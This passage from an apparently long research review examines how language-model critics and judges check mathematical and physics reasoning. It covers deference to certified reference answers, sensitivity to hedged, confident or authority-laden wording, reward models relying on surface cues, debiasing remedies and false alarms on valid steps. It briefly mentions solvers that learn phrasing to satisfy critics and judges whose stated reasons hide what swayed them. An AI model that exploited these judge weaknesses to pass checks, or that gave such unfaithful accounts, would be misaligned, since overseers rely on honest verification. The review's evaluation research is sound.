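The rule scores well because most of the flawed solutions have wrong answers. If w is the share of flawed solutions with wrong answers, and every sound solution reaches the right answer, the rule scores (1 + w)/2. For Sheng and colleagues' inequality problems, w is 0.6, so the rule would score 0.80. A critic that knows the answer could therefore score 0.80 without checking the reasoning.

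### Changing only the certified answer

Solutions with wrong answers may differ from those with hidden errors in other ways, such as how obvious the mistakes are. To rule this out, Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution fixed and changed only the answer that the prompt gave as correct. They tested seven of the critics this way, leaving out Kimi K3 because its service doesn't allow the low-randomness setting used for the others.

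For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the prompt said that the solution's wrong answer was correct. On average, the critics flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when the prompt gave them the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when it gave them no answer. So being given a false answer made the critics miss more errors than simply not having the true one.

The critics even passed solutions whose errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a critic had identified the exact step with the error without being given an answer. When the true answer was certified as correct, the critic passed the solution in only 2 of those cases. When the solution's own wrong answer was certified instead, it passed the solution in 98 (55.4%).

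The reverse test used 50 sound solutions. When the prompt labeled another model's wrong answer to the same question as correct, flagging rose by 58.0 percentage points. The table gives the change for each critic.

| Critic | Own wrong answer certified, compared with true answer | Own wrong answer certified, compared with no answer | Sound solution, wrong answer certified, compared with true answer |
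|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −19.5 | −18.3 | +20.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | −56.1 | −23.2 | +45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −74.4 | −24.4 | +72.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −81.5 | −58.5 | +66.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −79.3 | −26.8 | +72.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −72.0 | −57.3 | +63.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −78.7 | −64.1 | +65.8 |

The two best critics, Gemini and Fable 5, were no more resistant than the others to the influence of a supplied answer. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the flawed solutions when the prompt gave no answer and 19.2% when it certified their wrong answers as correct. DeepSeek's verdicts changed least, but only because it flagged nearly everything under any condition.

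Of the 199 new flags on sound solutions, 165 (82.9%) blamed an interior step instead of the conclusion. These flags mislead readers by pointing to a specific mistake that isn't there, but they are weaker evidence that the certificate changed how the critics read each step. The prompt asked for a step number and a reason, so a critic might have named a step even if it had inferred only that there was an error somewhere. The flawed solutions had a median length of 10 to 12.5 steps. If the sound ones were about as long, a critic that chose a step at random would have picked an interior one about 90% of the time.

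### The 24 hidden errors

The results on hidden errors are much less certain than those of the certificate test, because they come from 24 solutions. Most of the errors in these solutions also did little damage. Eight occurred in a line of reasoning that the solver later abandoned or corrected. Seven were side claims that the answer didn't need. Another seven were calculation errors that didn't affect the result, including one where a wrong factor appeared twice and squared to 1.

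Only two solutions failed to support their answers. One question asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The solution argued that the amplitude, a different quantity, goes down. The frequency also goes down, so the answer was right. The other question asked how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The solution wrongly claimed that two of them were equal, but they are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was right.

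A critic arguably does nothing wrong by passing a solution whose author has already corrected the mistake. But recall didn't improve for any of the four kinds of error, so corrected mistakes alone don't explain the result.

The labels are another weak point. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models debated all of them. The physicists and the models agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time, but when both named a step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which source had proposed which label. He decided the labels of 16 of the 24 solutions with hidden errors.

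The labellers also had the reference answers, so they may have overlooked errors for the same reason the critics did. Other collections of human labels carry this risk, including *The Open Proof Corpus*, whose graders saw a correct solution beside each proof, along with possible problems that a model had identified.

These doubts apply less to the certificate test, because its main comparison needs only solutions with wrong answers, and the two sources agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the answer was right.

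### Bias or sound inference

As Yeadon and colleagues accept, a critic can be justified in trusting a reliable answer, because a right answer makes sound reasoning more likely. Errors appear in 107 of the 237 solutions (45%), but in only 24 of the 154 with right answers (16%).

How far a right answer should reassure a critic depends on what the critic has already found. Suppose that after reading a solution without the answer, a critic puts the chance of an error at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. In this set, a flawed solution is 24/107, or 0.22, times as likely as a sound one to have a right answer. If that evidence is independent of what the critic noticed while reading, the new odds are

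4 × 0.22 ≈ 0.9 to 1,

or about 47%, and withdrawing the flag is reasonable. If the critic had been 99% sure, the odds would fall from 99 to about 22, which still means a 96% chance of an error. A critic that has substituted a number into an identity and found the two sides unequal should be at least that sure, and should keep its flag whatever the answer is.

Whether the critics were right to drop more than half of their correct diagnoses therefore depends on how sure they had been. The condition in which they could revise a first verdict is a more direct test. A critic that weighs the evidence should withdraw flags more often from sound solutions than from solutions with hidden errors, where it is more likely to have found a real error.

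Seeing the certified answer led critics to withdraw, on average, 41.4% of their flags on sound solutions and 18.9% of their flags on solutions with hidden errors. To get these figures, the researchers subtracted the rate of withdrawal when the prompt only invited the critic to reconsider, since some critics change their minds whenever they are asked again. Among the critics with enough cases to judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro separated the two groups most clearly. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B withdrew flags at about the same rate from both groups, which looks like simple deference to the answer.

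The dependence on the answer is partly sound inference, at least in the better critics, but it is still a serious problem for tests. A test should predict how a critic will perform in use, and people often need critics because nobody knows the answer. When people do know it, the critic's remaining job is to find errors that the answer doesn't reveal, and certification didn't help with those.

Reference answers can also be wrong. Of 99 questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. They corrected the answers they used, but an uncorrected answer key would reward a critic for passing any solution that made the same mistake.

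### Wrong references in other tests

The Durham University group behind this work found similar deference in exam marking. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five models marked 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and three people had marked them. The models marked the answers once without a solution, once with the correct solution, and once with a corrupted solution, which might have a flipped sign or a value ten times too large.

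The models' average mark was off by 12.7% of the available marks without a solution, 8.3% with the correct one and 31.6% with the false one. Many correct answers got almost no marks because they differed from the false solution. The false solution had less effect on how the models ranked the answers. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.849 without a solution and 0.772 with a false one, so the models were still judging the physics to some extent.

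This is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because the prompt told the models to compare each answer with the solution and mark strictly. They also had to mark without writing any reasoning. Most of the questions were worth one or two marks, so the study measures how models mark short answers more than how they check long arguments.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found the same pattern outside physics. Experts judged 1,200 model answers to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning, and the researchers measured how well model judges agreed with the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.69 when the judges had a reference answer written by a person, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. Agreement was 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question, so the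 wrong content caused the drop, not the extra text.

A warning in the prompt may not be enough to prevent this. *OPV* (2025) includes a warning in its process-checking prompt that a reference solution may have gaps and is a guide, not an absolute standard. But the critics in the Humanity's Last Exam study were given similar warnings and still followed the answer.

### Answers that critics work out themselves

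Khalifa and colleagues found that critics sometimes solve the problem themselves, even without a reference answer. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as critics without reference answers and found that critics tend to use their own answer as the reference. The study counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right.

Critics rejected right answers more often on harder problems. Among GPT-4o's critiques that wrongly rejected an answer to a hard problem, 39.1% contained a mistake in the critic's own solution. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these mistakes are a major cause of false alarms. That is likely, but the figure would be easier to interpret alongside the share of correct acceptances that contained such mistakes. It also leaves most of the false alarms unexplained.

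Comparing answers can even produce results worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options, and a critic always chooses a wrong one. It then rejects every right answer. When the solver is also wrong, the two choose the same option about half the time, so the critic rejects only about half of the wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy is about (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why critics scored below 0.5 on hard logic questions with few options.

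A critic's own wrong answer can mislead it. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrote its own reference answer to each question and then judged which of two other answers was correct. Its agreement with the experts was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it couldn't. Its wrong references probably caused much of that drop, because references written by people restored much of the agreement. Some of the drop could also have occurred because those questions were harder to judge.

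Taking the reference from a different model doesn't fully solve the problem. *Grading the Graders* (2026) classifies such a reference as external but not independent, because both models may make the same kinds of error. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used test, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

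### Hiding the conclusion

A critic with no reference answer still sees the solution's own conclusion, which might influence its verdict. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues also showed the critics one step at a time, along with the earlier steps but none of the later ones. A solution counted as flagged if the critic flagged any step, and the first flagged step counted as the error's location.

The critics did slightly worse this way than when they saw the whole solution without a reference answer. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.637 to 0.614 and the share of first errors located fell from 26.1% to 19.6%, while the share of flawed solutions missed rose from 38.3% to 42.2%. The researchers consider this consistent with critics using the conclusion as a clue.

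Other explanations are possible. The critics also couldn't see later steps, where a contradiction can expose an earlier mistake, and they judged each step separately, which gave them more chances to raise a false alarm. But the published figures together imply that the critics passed about 65% of sound solutions in both conditions, so they did worse mainly because they missed more errors. A cleaner test would remove only the final answer, although the last few lines of a calculation often reveal it.

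The conclusion can't be hidden from the critic when a problem is worded "prove that", because it is part of the problem. This can mislead the critic if the conclusion is false. *QEDBENCH* includes an algorithms problem that requires proving a claim that is false in one direction. Some solvers noticed and gave a counterexample, but the model judges marked them down. DeepSeek-V3 called for a "significant deduction", and Gemini 3.0 Pro took off a tenth of the marks because the solver had dismissed the premise.

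### Measuring the check of the reasoning

A test of whether critics can check reasoning should include a run without the reference answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues recommend this, and they also recommend reporting results separately for solutions whose answers reveal an error and those whose answers don't. The second group should include sound solutions as well as flawed ones, because recall alone is misleading.

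They also recommend reporting whether the critic finds the step containing the error, because comparing answers can't locate it. The answer-only rule's score should appear beside the critic's so that readers can see how much of the result a simple comparison could explain.

Another check is to swap the answer the prompt presents as correct while keeping the solution the same, which requires no new solutions or step labels. If the critic's verdict changes, the test is partly measuring its reliance on the reference answer.

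*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit. For everyday use, a reasonable compromise is to get the critic's verdict before revealing the answer. This approach located more first errors than any other condition in the Humanity's Last Exam study. The user should still keep the original verdict, because some of the flags that a critic withdraws after seeing a right answer are correct.

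## Confident, authoritative and formulaic phrasing

A critic can reach a different verdict on the same solution when it is given a reference answer. Rewording the solution might also change the verdict, even if the mathematics stays the same.

Three features of wording could lead a critic to miss an error. Suppose a solution gives the derivative of x + 4/x as 1 − 4/x instead of 1 − 4/x². It could state the same error with more or less certainty, as in "I think the derivative is 1 − 4/x" or "The derivative is unquestionably 1 − 4/x". It could appeal to authority or consensus, as in "Experts agree that the derivative is 1 − 4/x". Or it could use the standard wording of a textbook proof, as in "Differentiating term by term, we obtain 1 − 4/x".

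Some formulaic phrases are part of a proof's logic as well as its tone. "By symmetry, we may assume that a ≤ b" means that the other case needs no separate argument, and "by the mean value theorem" is the reason for a step. "Clearly" may appear where a reason is missing, and the step is then unjustified however confident it sounds. A critic should pay attention to these phrases, so a test of how wording alone affects a critic has to leave them unchanged.

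### Changing only the wording

To isolate a cue, a tester rewords a solution without changing any claim or inference. The critic then judges both versions. If the verdict changes, the wording or chance could be the cause, because a model may give different verdicts on the same text.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, allow for chance by submitting the original text twice. They measure

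effect of the cue = share of verdicts that change when the cue is added − share that change on a plain repeat.

On one of the two question sets, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts when it received the same prompts again. If a cue changed 12% of its verdicts on that set, only about 3 percentage points would be due to the cue.

This test, like any test of a critic, needs both sound and flawed solutions. For a PRM, it should also record the scores, because a score can change a lot without crossing the threshold.

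### Why a critic might learn these cues

A PRM learns from text labelled correct (z = 1) or incorrect (z = 0). As Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, training commonly adjusts the model's score r to reduce

−[z log r + (1 − z) log(1 − r)].

This penalty is small when correct solutions score near 1 and incorrect ones near 0. It doesn't depend on how the model arrives at a score, so any feature that helps predict the label can influence that score.

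Fluent, assured solutions may be correct more often than hesitant ones, since a solver who is lost tends to hesitate. If 80% of the assured solutions in a training set are correct and 50% of the hesitant ones are, the odds of being correct are 4 to 1 for an assured solution and 1 to 1 for a hesitant one.

Suppose a critic finds weak evidence of an error in the mathematics, which halves the odds that the solution is correct. If this evidence is independent of the wording, the assured solution has a 67% chance of being correct and the hesitant one 33%. With a threshold of 50%, the critic accepts the first and rejects the second solely because of their wording. If the critic instead finds strong evidence that divides the odds by 100, the chances fall to about 4% and 1%, and it rejects both.

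Prompted critics could learn the same association from ordinary text, because textbooks are usually more formal and more reliable than casual posts. This is a plausible hypothesis. If it is correct, cues should matter most when a critic is unsure.

Results from typed decision models partly support the prediction. Most of these models are language models adapted to return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them on pairs of answers. In most tests, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts models had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. However, an emotional tone, or an invented citation on the better answer, reversed even confident verdicts.

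### What PRM scores respond to

Xu and colleagues altered the question or the steps and measured how much the scores changed. They tested three PRMs and a model that scores whole solutions. In the detailed score comparisons, which used the smallest PRM, removing the question usually changed the score least. Replacing the question or changing its numbers changed it more. Removing all the steps and leaving only the final answer generally changed the score most.

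They also had each model choose among several attempts at a problem. The table shows the percentage of right answers when the PRMs chose from eight attempts, averaged over four collections of problems.

| What the PRM received | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PRM used | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.2 | 66.7 | 33.0 |
| Solution without question | 66.0 | 65.8 | 31.1 |
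| First half of steps removed | 65.5 | 66.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.2 | 64.3 | 29.7 |
| Solution with another question | 65.2 | 64.4 | 23.2 |

The Llama PRM raised the success rate by 8.2 points when given the question and by 6.3 points when not, so most of its benefit came from reading the solution alone. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is consistent more than whether it correctly solves the problem.

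Their results don't fully establish this. A solution often repeats the important parts of the question, so even a careful mathematician could find many errors, such as the false derivative, without seeing the question. A critic should also give a solution a lower score when it is paired with a different question, because it no longer answers what was asked. These experiments show that a PRM can rely heavily on the solution's text, but they don't show that it relies on tone, because they change the content rather than the wording.

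More direct evidence suggests that ordinary rewording has little effect on PRMs. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that restyling solutions without changing their meaning barely affected two PRMs' scores, although both PRMs caught logical defects inconsistently. In PRMBench, PRMs did slightly better on confident false statements than on plain ones, possibly because the confident ones tended to come late in the solutions.

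A critic's scores can be unaffected by changes in style even if it is poor at checking reasoning. For example, it might give a flawed proof the same high score in two different wordings.

### Hedges and expressions of certainty

Most tests of wording use general judges, which are language models that mark or compare whole answers without having to locate a faulty step. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added common expressions of certainty and doubt to short factual answers. Human annotators refined the wording to sound natural. Five judges then marked each answer right or wrong using a reference answer. The table shows GPT-4o's mistakes when judging answers that GPT-4 wrote.

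| Wording | Right answers rejected (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.3 | 17.9 |
| Certain | 8.8 | 16.7 |
| Hedged | 26.3 | 11.4 |

Hedging made GPT-4o much stricter with right answers and somewhat stricter with wrong ones. Expressing certainty did not help wrong answers pass. Most of the other judges also treated neutral answers most favourably and hedged ones least favourably, but GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more right answers when they were hedged. Human judges were almost unaffected. They were 87.3% accurate on neutral and certain answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones.

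Some hedges arguably changed the content of the answer. One answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer" before giving a name, and a strict marker could reasonably treat this as declining to answer. The large effect on GPT-4o's judgments may therefore come partly from applying such a rule. These judges are also old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current models.

A newer test has a similar problem. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tests eight scalar reward models, which give a whole response one score, on 1,203 pairs of responses, each with a sound response and a flawed one of similar length. These models are not step-level critics, and developers commonly train such models on preferences between responses instead of labels for individual steps.

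In one category of legal and compliance questions, the flawed response in each pair left out appropriate hedges. The eight models preferred the sound response in 60.0% of pairs on average, ten points better than guessing. The two worst models preferred it in 21.43% and 40.00% of pairs, and the other six in 57.14% to 77.14%.

The models gave these hedges too little weight, but the test doesn't separate the effect of wording from the effect of content. A caveat in a legal answer may state when a rule applies, so deleting it can make the answer wrong, just as omitting "for x > 0" can in mathematics. Deleting "I think" from a sound calculation would change nothing important.

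### Three cues in newer judges

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separately tested how certainty, invented academic authority and textbook formatting affect judges. Each test had 500 pairs of right and wrong answers. The first two tests used questions about common misconceptions, and the third used grade-school mathematics. A language model rewrote the wrong answers to include the cue and made the right ones plainer or more hesitant. The judges then chose which answer was correct. The table shows the percentage of right choices.

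| Cue on the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty, with the right answer hedged | 99.0 | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| Invented academic authority | 78.8 | 71.2 | 51.0 |
| Textbook formatting | 97.6 | 95.2 | 91.2 |

The study doesn't report accuracy on the same pairs without the cues, and the table gives only an upper bound on the harm they did. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so certainty lowered it by at most 1.0 point for Claude and by less than 8 points for the other two models. Textbook formatting lowered it by at most 2.4 to 8.8 points, depending on the model. Some of these mistakes would probably have occurred without the cues.

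Invented authority looks much more harmful. Harder questions are unlikely to explain the drop from 99.0% to 78.8%, because the questions came from the same source as those in the certainty test. But citing an authority can also change what an answer claims. One question was what link Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on autism confirmed. The paper was fraudulent and confirmed no link, but the rewritten wrong answer was that Wakefield "documented" one. A judge might choose that answer because it describes what the paper claimed.

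The formatting test comes closest of the three to testing formulaic proof wording, but it used equations, headings and boxed answers instead of phrases such as "we obtain". The problems were also simple enough for a judge to solve and compare answers. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether polished wording makes an unsupported step in a hard proof look valid.

### Authority can help or hurt an answer

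Many tests put an authority cue only on the wrong answer. A judge that rejects every answer with a citation will then look accurate, even though it would also reject right ones. Lukassen and colleagues avoided this problem by putting invented citations on the better answer as well as the worse one.

The typed decision models mostly became less likely to choose an answer when it carried a citation. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, but fell to 41% when it was on the better one. The five general judges from 2026 were also biased when the citation was on the better answer, and they reacted to authority no less strongly than the judges from 2024.

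This seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' results, in which judges often chose wrong answers that cited invented sources. The kind of question may explain the difference. Lukassen and colleagues tested citations on varied user requests, many without a single factual answer. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that claims of authority attached to wrong answers misled reasoning models more often on factual questions, including mathematics, than on questions about which response people prefer. On one set of preference questions, these claims even raised accuracy by 8%.

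A fabricated citation is a real defect even if the response's main claim is right, so judges that penalize it aren't necessarily biased. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only a test with real citations could show whether these judges are too suspicious.

Appeals to majority opinion biased five of the eight typed decision models but none of the general judges from 2026. Qwen3.8-27B changed 6% of its verdicts beyond chance when told that a majority preferred the worse answer, while two decision models built on it changed 26% and 27%. Adapting the model to return probabilities may have made it more susceptible, but the decision models also gave no explanations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

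A judge's explanation may not show that authority influenced the judge. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges most favoured responses labelled as coming from an expert, then a person, then a language model, then an unknown source. Their written reasons did not mention these labels.

Checking the facts may not be enough either. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to a database confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, but still gave the work a failing grade because of a false "expert" assessment. This is only one example, and the assessment came from outside the work being judged, much like a false reference answer.

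### How strong the effect is

The direct evidence on PRMs suggests that ordinary rewording has very little effect on them, but it covers only two models and doesn't test expressions of certainty or appeals to authority. Results from the typed decision models suggest that such cues can strongly affect a model that returns only probabilities, but those models compare whole answers and are trained differently from PRMs. It is too early to assume either that PRMs share this weakness or that they are immune to it.

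The effect on prompted critics seems modest on average. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasive language made prompted judges score flawed mathematics solutions higher, by up to 8% on average. An increase of that size may not change a pass-or-fail verdict, though it could in close cases. None of these studies measured whether wording changes which step a critic names as the first error, so the effect on locating errors remains uncertain.

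The effect on general judges depends heavily on the cue. Certainty and textbook formatting had at most a small effect on Claude Opus 4.6, while invented authority probably caused many more mistakes. Judges sometimes trust a cited answer and sometimes penalise it.

### Warnings and second opinions

Yin and colleagues tested two remedies that need no further training. One adds a warning about a particular cue to the judge's prompt. The other, self-critique, has the judge examine its first verdict for bias and then decide again. The table gives average accuracy for the three judges, in percent.

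| Cue | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 94.7 | 97.1 | 97.3 |
| Invented authority | 67.0 | 82.7 | 77.5 |
| Textbook formatting | 94.7 | 94.1 | 97.1 |
| Claimed majority | 91.3 | 93.9 | 95.5 |

The warning worked best against invented authority. Claude Opus 4.6 had chosen the wrong answer in 106 of those 500 pairs. The warning corrected 62 of these mistakes, while self-critique corrected only 28. During self-critique, Claude often recognised that a citation was fabricated and the claim was false, but decided that its own verdict was unbiased. The self-critique prompt focused Claude on why it had chosen the answer, which distracted it from the more useful question of whether the answer was right.

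Claude's accuracy also improved more when the prompt named the cue. On the authority test, it rose from 78.8% to 80.8% when Claude checked only for "any systematic bias", and to 84.4% when the prompt named authority.

These gains are hard to interpret because the authority cue was always attached to the wrong answer. A warning that makes a judge suspicious of all citations would raise the judge's score here but could also make it wrongly flag sound, well-sourced answers. A fair test would put citations on both right and wrong answers, as Lukassen and colleagues did.

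### Editing a reward model

Liu and colleagues' remedy, HARVE, changes the reward model itself. A scalar reward model turns a response into a list of numbers, h, and multiplies them by a list of weights, w, to get a score. Liu and colleagues took training pairs in which the model preferred the flawed response and averaged the difference between the two responses' values of h. They did this separately for several kinds of flaw, which gave a direction for each kind. They then reduced the weight that the model gave to those directions:

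new w = w − αPw,

where P picks out the part of w that lies along the directions, and α controls the size of the correction.

In the results table, the edit raised the eight models' average preference for sound responses in the targeted categories from 62.3% to 86.2%, a gain of about 24 points, although the paper's text gives 21.1. On a separate mathematics test, five models improved and three got worse. One of those three, the model that had done worst on missing hedges, fell from 36.23% to 28.86%, so removing its sensitivity to one set of cues may also have removed something useful.

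Many PRMs also calculate their scores from internal lists of numbers, so a similar edit might work on them. But Liu and colleagues tested only scalar reward models, and users can't edit a proprietary critic's weights.

### Rewriting solutions in neutral language

Another remedy is to rewrite every solution in neutral language before giving it to the critic. The rewriter would remove "I think", "unquestionably" and claims about who agrees, but keep the equations, conditions, named theorems and order of the steps. Unlike a warning, this doesn't rely on the critic to ignore the original phrasing.

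The GPT-4o results above give a rough idea of how much neutral rewriting could help. If a perfect rewriter turned the hedged answers back into neutral ones, the share of right answers that GPT-4o rejected would fall from 26.3% to 7.3%, but the share of wrong answers it accepted would rise from 11.4% to 17.9%. Average accuracy on the two groups would rise from 81.2% to 87.4%. Neutral wording removes one influence on the verdict but doesn't make the critic better at checking the content.

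Rewriting might also remove phrases that a model learned while being trained to satisfy a critic.

The main risk is that the rewriter changes the mathematics. A language model might silently correct 1 − 4/x to 1 − 4/x², and the critic would then pass the corrected solution instead of judging the original. It could also delete a condition that looks like a hedge, or add a reason that fills a gap in the argument. Yin and colleagues told their rewriting model not to fix errors in the mathematics solutions, and a manual check of 50 examples for each cue found that the content was unchanged. Those solutions and answers were short, so longer proofs would need more careful checks.

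A program can confirm that the equations are the same in both versions, but someone still has to read the conditions and reasons to check them. The critic can then judge both versions, and a person can review any solution on which the verdicts differ. Both verdicts can be wrong even when they agree, because the critic may miss the same error twice.

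## False alarms on valid but unusual steps

A critic can reject a correct answer because the wording is hedged or because the mathematics is valid but unexpected. People then have to investigate a mistake that isn't there or risk throwing away good work.

### What sets off a false alarm

An unfamiliar method can trigger a false alarm. To show that x + 4/x is at least 4 for positive x, a solver might rewrite the expression as (√x − 2/√x)² + 4. This is correct, but a critic may treat calculus as the standard method and flag the missing derivative. PRMBench tests for this with error-free solutions that reach the same answer by several methods.

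A critic may also object to a valid step because it uses a theorem that the problem doesn't mention or leaves out routine work. For example, "since x is positive, the claim follows from (x − 2)² ≥ 0" is sound but leaves the algebra to the reader. In the MATP study of logic problems, prompted critics often rejected compressed steps like this.

Abandoned attempts are harder to classify. Suppose a solver guesses that the minimum is 5, notices that x = 2 gives 4, and starts again. The guess is false, but nothing later depends on it. Flagging it is a false alarm if the critic is supposed to judge whether the solution proves its result, but correct if the critic is supposed to find the first false statement. The study based on Humanity's Last Exam used the second rule, so some of its hidden errors were in abandoned lines.

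Unstated conventions also cause false alarms. The derivative of log x is 1/x if log means the natural logarithm, but not if it means the logarithm to base 2 or 10. A critic that assumes base 2 or 10 when the solution uses the natural logarithm will flag a correct derivative as an error. A wrong reference answer can cause false alarms even on ordinary steps.

### How small rates add up

A sound solution passes only if the critic accepts every step. If the critic flags each valid step with probability f, independently of the others, the probability that it flags a sound solution of n steps is

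1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A critic that wrongly flags 2% of valid steps will flag a sound 30-step solution 45% of the time. The table gives this percentage for solutions of different lengths.

| False alarms per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 14 | 39 |
| 2% | 18 | 45 | 87 |
| 5% | 40 | 79 | 99 |

To flag no more than 5% of sound 30-step solutions, a critic needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.17% per step. Current critics can far exceed this rate on hard material. GPT-5 flagged 5.6% of the correct steps in *Hard2Verify*. At that rate, it would flag about 40% of sound solutions with nine steps, roughly the average length in that set.

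False alarms are unlikely to be independent, though. A critic that wrongly flags a piece of notation may flag it every time it appears, so its false alarms will cluster in a few solutions. With a 2% false-alarm rate per step and 30 steps per solution, the share of sound solutions flagged could be as low as 2%, if the false alarms always occur together, or as high as 60%, if no solution has more than one. Testers therefore have to measure false alarms on whole sound solutions instead of calculating them from the rate per step.

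### Flawed steps and open steps

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested a critic that distinguishes a step it can show to be wrong from one it merely can't confirm. The test set has 21 AI-written answers to First Proof questions, of which experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid.

The critic is an agent, a language model that works through a task over many rounds and can search the web. It splits the proof into steps and marks each one "open". It then tries to write out each step in full, listing the parts of the proof, outside results, and routine facts that the step uses. The agent marks a step "verified" only if this expanded version is complete and every outside result has a proof or a precise source. It marks a step "flawed" only if it finds a specific error, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem.

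The agent then checks each supposed flaw again. If the objection doesn't hold up, or is only a quibble about wording or a standard convention, the step goes back to "open". This matters because false alarms add up across steps. If the second check dismissed three-quarters of them, the false alarm rate per step would fall from 2% to 0.5%, and the share of sound 30-step solutions flagged would fall from 45% to 14%, again assuming independence.

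Sun compared the agent with three simpler critics, all using GPT-5.4. The table gives the average number of correct verdicts over three runs. For an invalid proof, the critic also had to identify a faulty step.

| Critic | Valid proofs passed (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Strict prompt, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
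| Sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

All three simpler critics accepted an invalid proof that relied on a false rule about covering spaces in topology, stated as if it were standard. They also rejected valid proofs because of unexplained notation or gaps that didn't exist.

The agent missed no errors, but it raised about as many false alarms as the others. It caught one more invalid proof than the sentence-by-sentence critic but passed one fewer valid proof. Sun presents the agent as a clear improvement, which is true for missed errors, but 21 proofs are too few to show that it is better overall.

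The First Proof material is also public, so a model may have seen discussions of these proofs in training. Sun discarded runs whose logs showed exposure to the material. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find flaws or gaps, and Sun suspects that leaked material helped it.

### The three valid proofs that did not pass

All three rejected proofs (7B, 10A and 10B) came from Aletheia, an AI system for mathematical research. Each depended on an unstated convention.

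Proof 7B concerns subgroups of certain Lie groups, which describe continuous symmetries. Specialists in this area assume these groups are linear, which roughly means that matrices can represent them, but the general definition also allows nonlinear ones. The agent noticed this and didn't add the missing assumption, so it couldn't verify the proof.

It did verify 7B in a later run, when Sun supplied the assumption along with a sketch of the reference solution. Because Sun supplied both, the result doesn't show that stating the convention alone would have been enough.

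The run shows the second check working. The agent had marked a step as flawed because a published theorem seemed to contradict it. When it reread the source, it found that the theorem was about a different mathematical object, so it reopened the step.

Proofs 10A and 10B use a positive semidefinite matrix, which is a symmetric matrix M for which xᵀMx is never negative. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, as in

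M = [1 0; 0 0], for which xᵀMx = x₁².

The proofs take reciprocals of diagonal entries, which fails if an entry is 0. The experts assumed that the entries were positive, as they typically are for matrices in this field. The agent followed the stated definition and marked the proofs as flawed. Its objection was mathematically correct, but one added sentence would have answered it, so whether this counts as a false alarm depends on the intended reader.

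The agent's second check should have treated this as a matter of convention and reopened the step, but the proofs still wouldn't have passed. The agent rejects a proof after five rounds in a row without progress, even if it has found no flaw, so the final verdict loses the distinction the agent was designed to make. Reporting "no flaw found, but this step needs the group to be linear" would have been much more useful to the author of 7B than a rejection.

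Sun also found a problem in how the agent judges proofs by contradiction, which assume the opposite of the claim and deliberately derive something absurd. In a separate test, the agent rejected a shortened invalid proof of this kind in nine of ten runs. But it justified its "flawed" verdicts by saying that the faulty step contradicted the rest of the argument, an objection that would also rule out a valid proof by contradiction.

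### A judge that wanted every rule listed

*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* contains a simpler case, in which the overly strict judge rejected a proof that a whole number is divisible by 11 exactly when the alternating sum of its digits is. For example, the alternating sum for 2,728 is 8 − 2 + 7 − 2 = 11, so 2,728 is divisible by 11.

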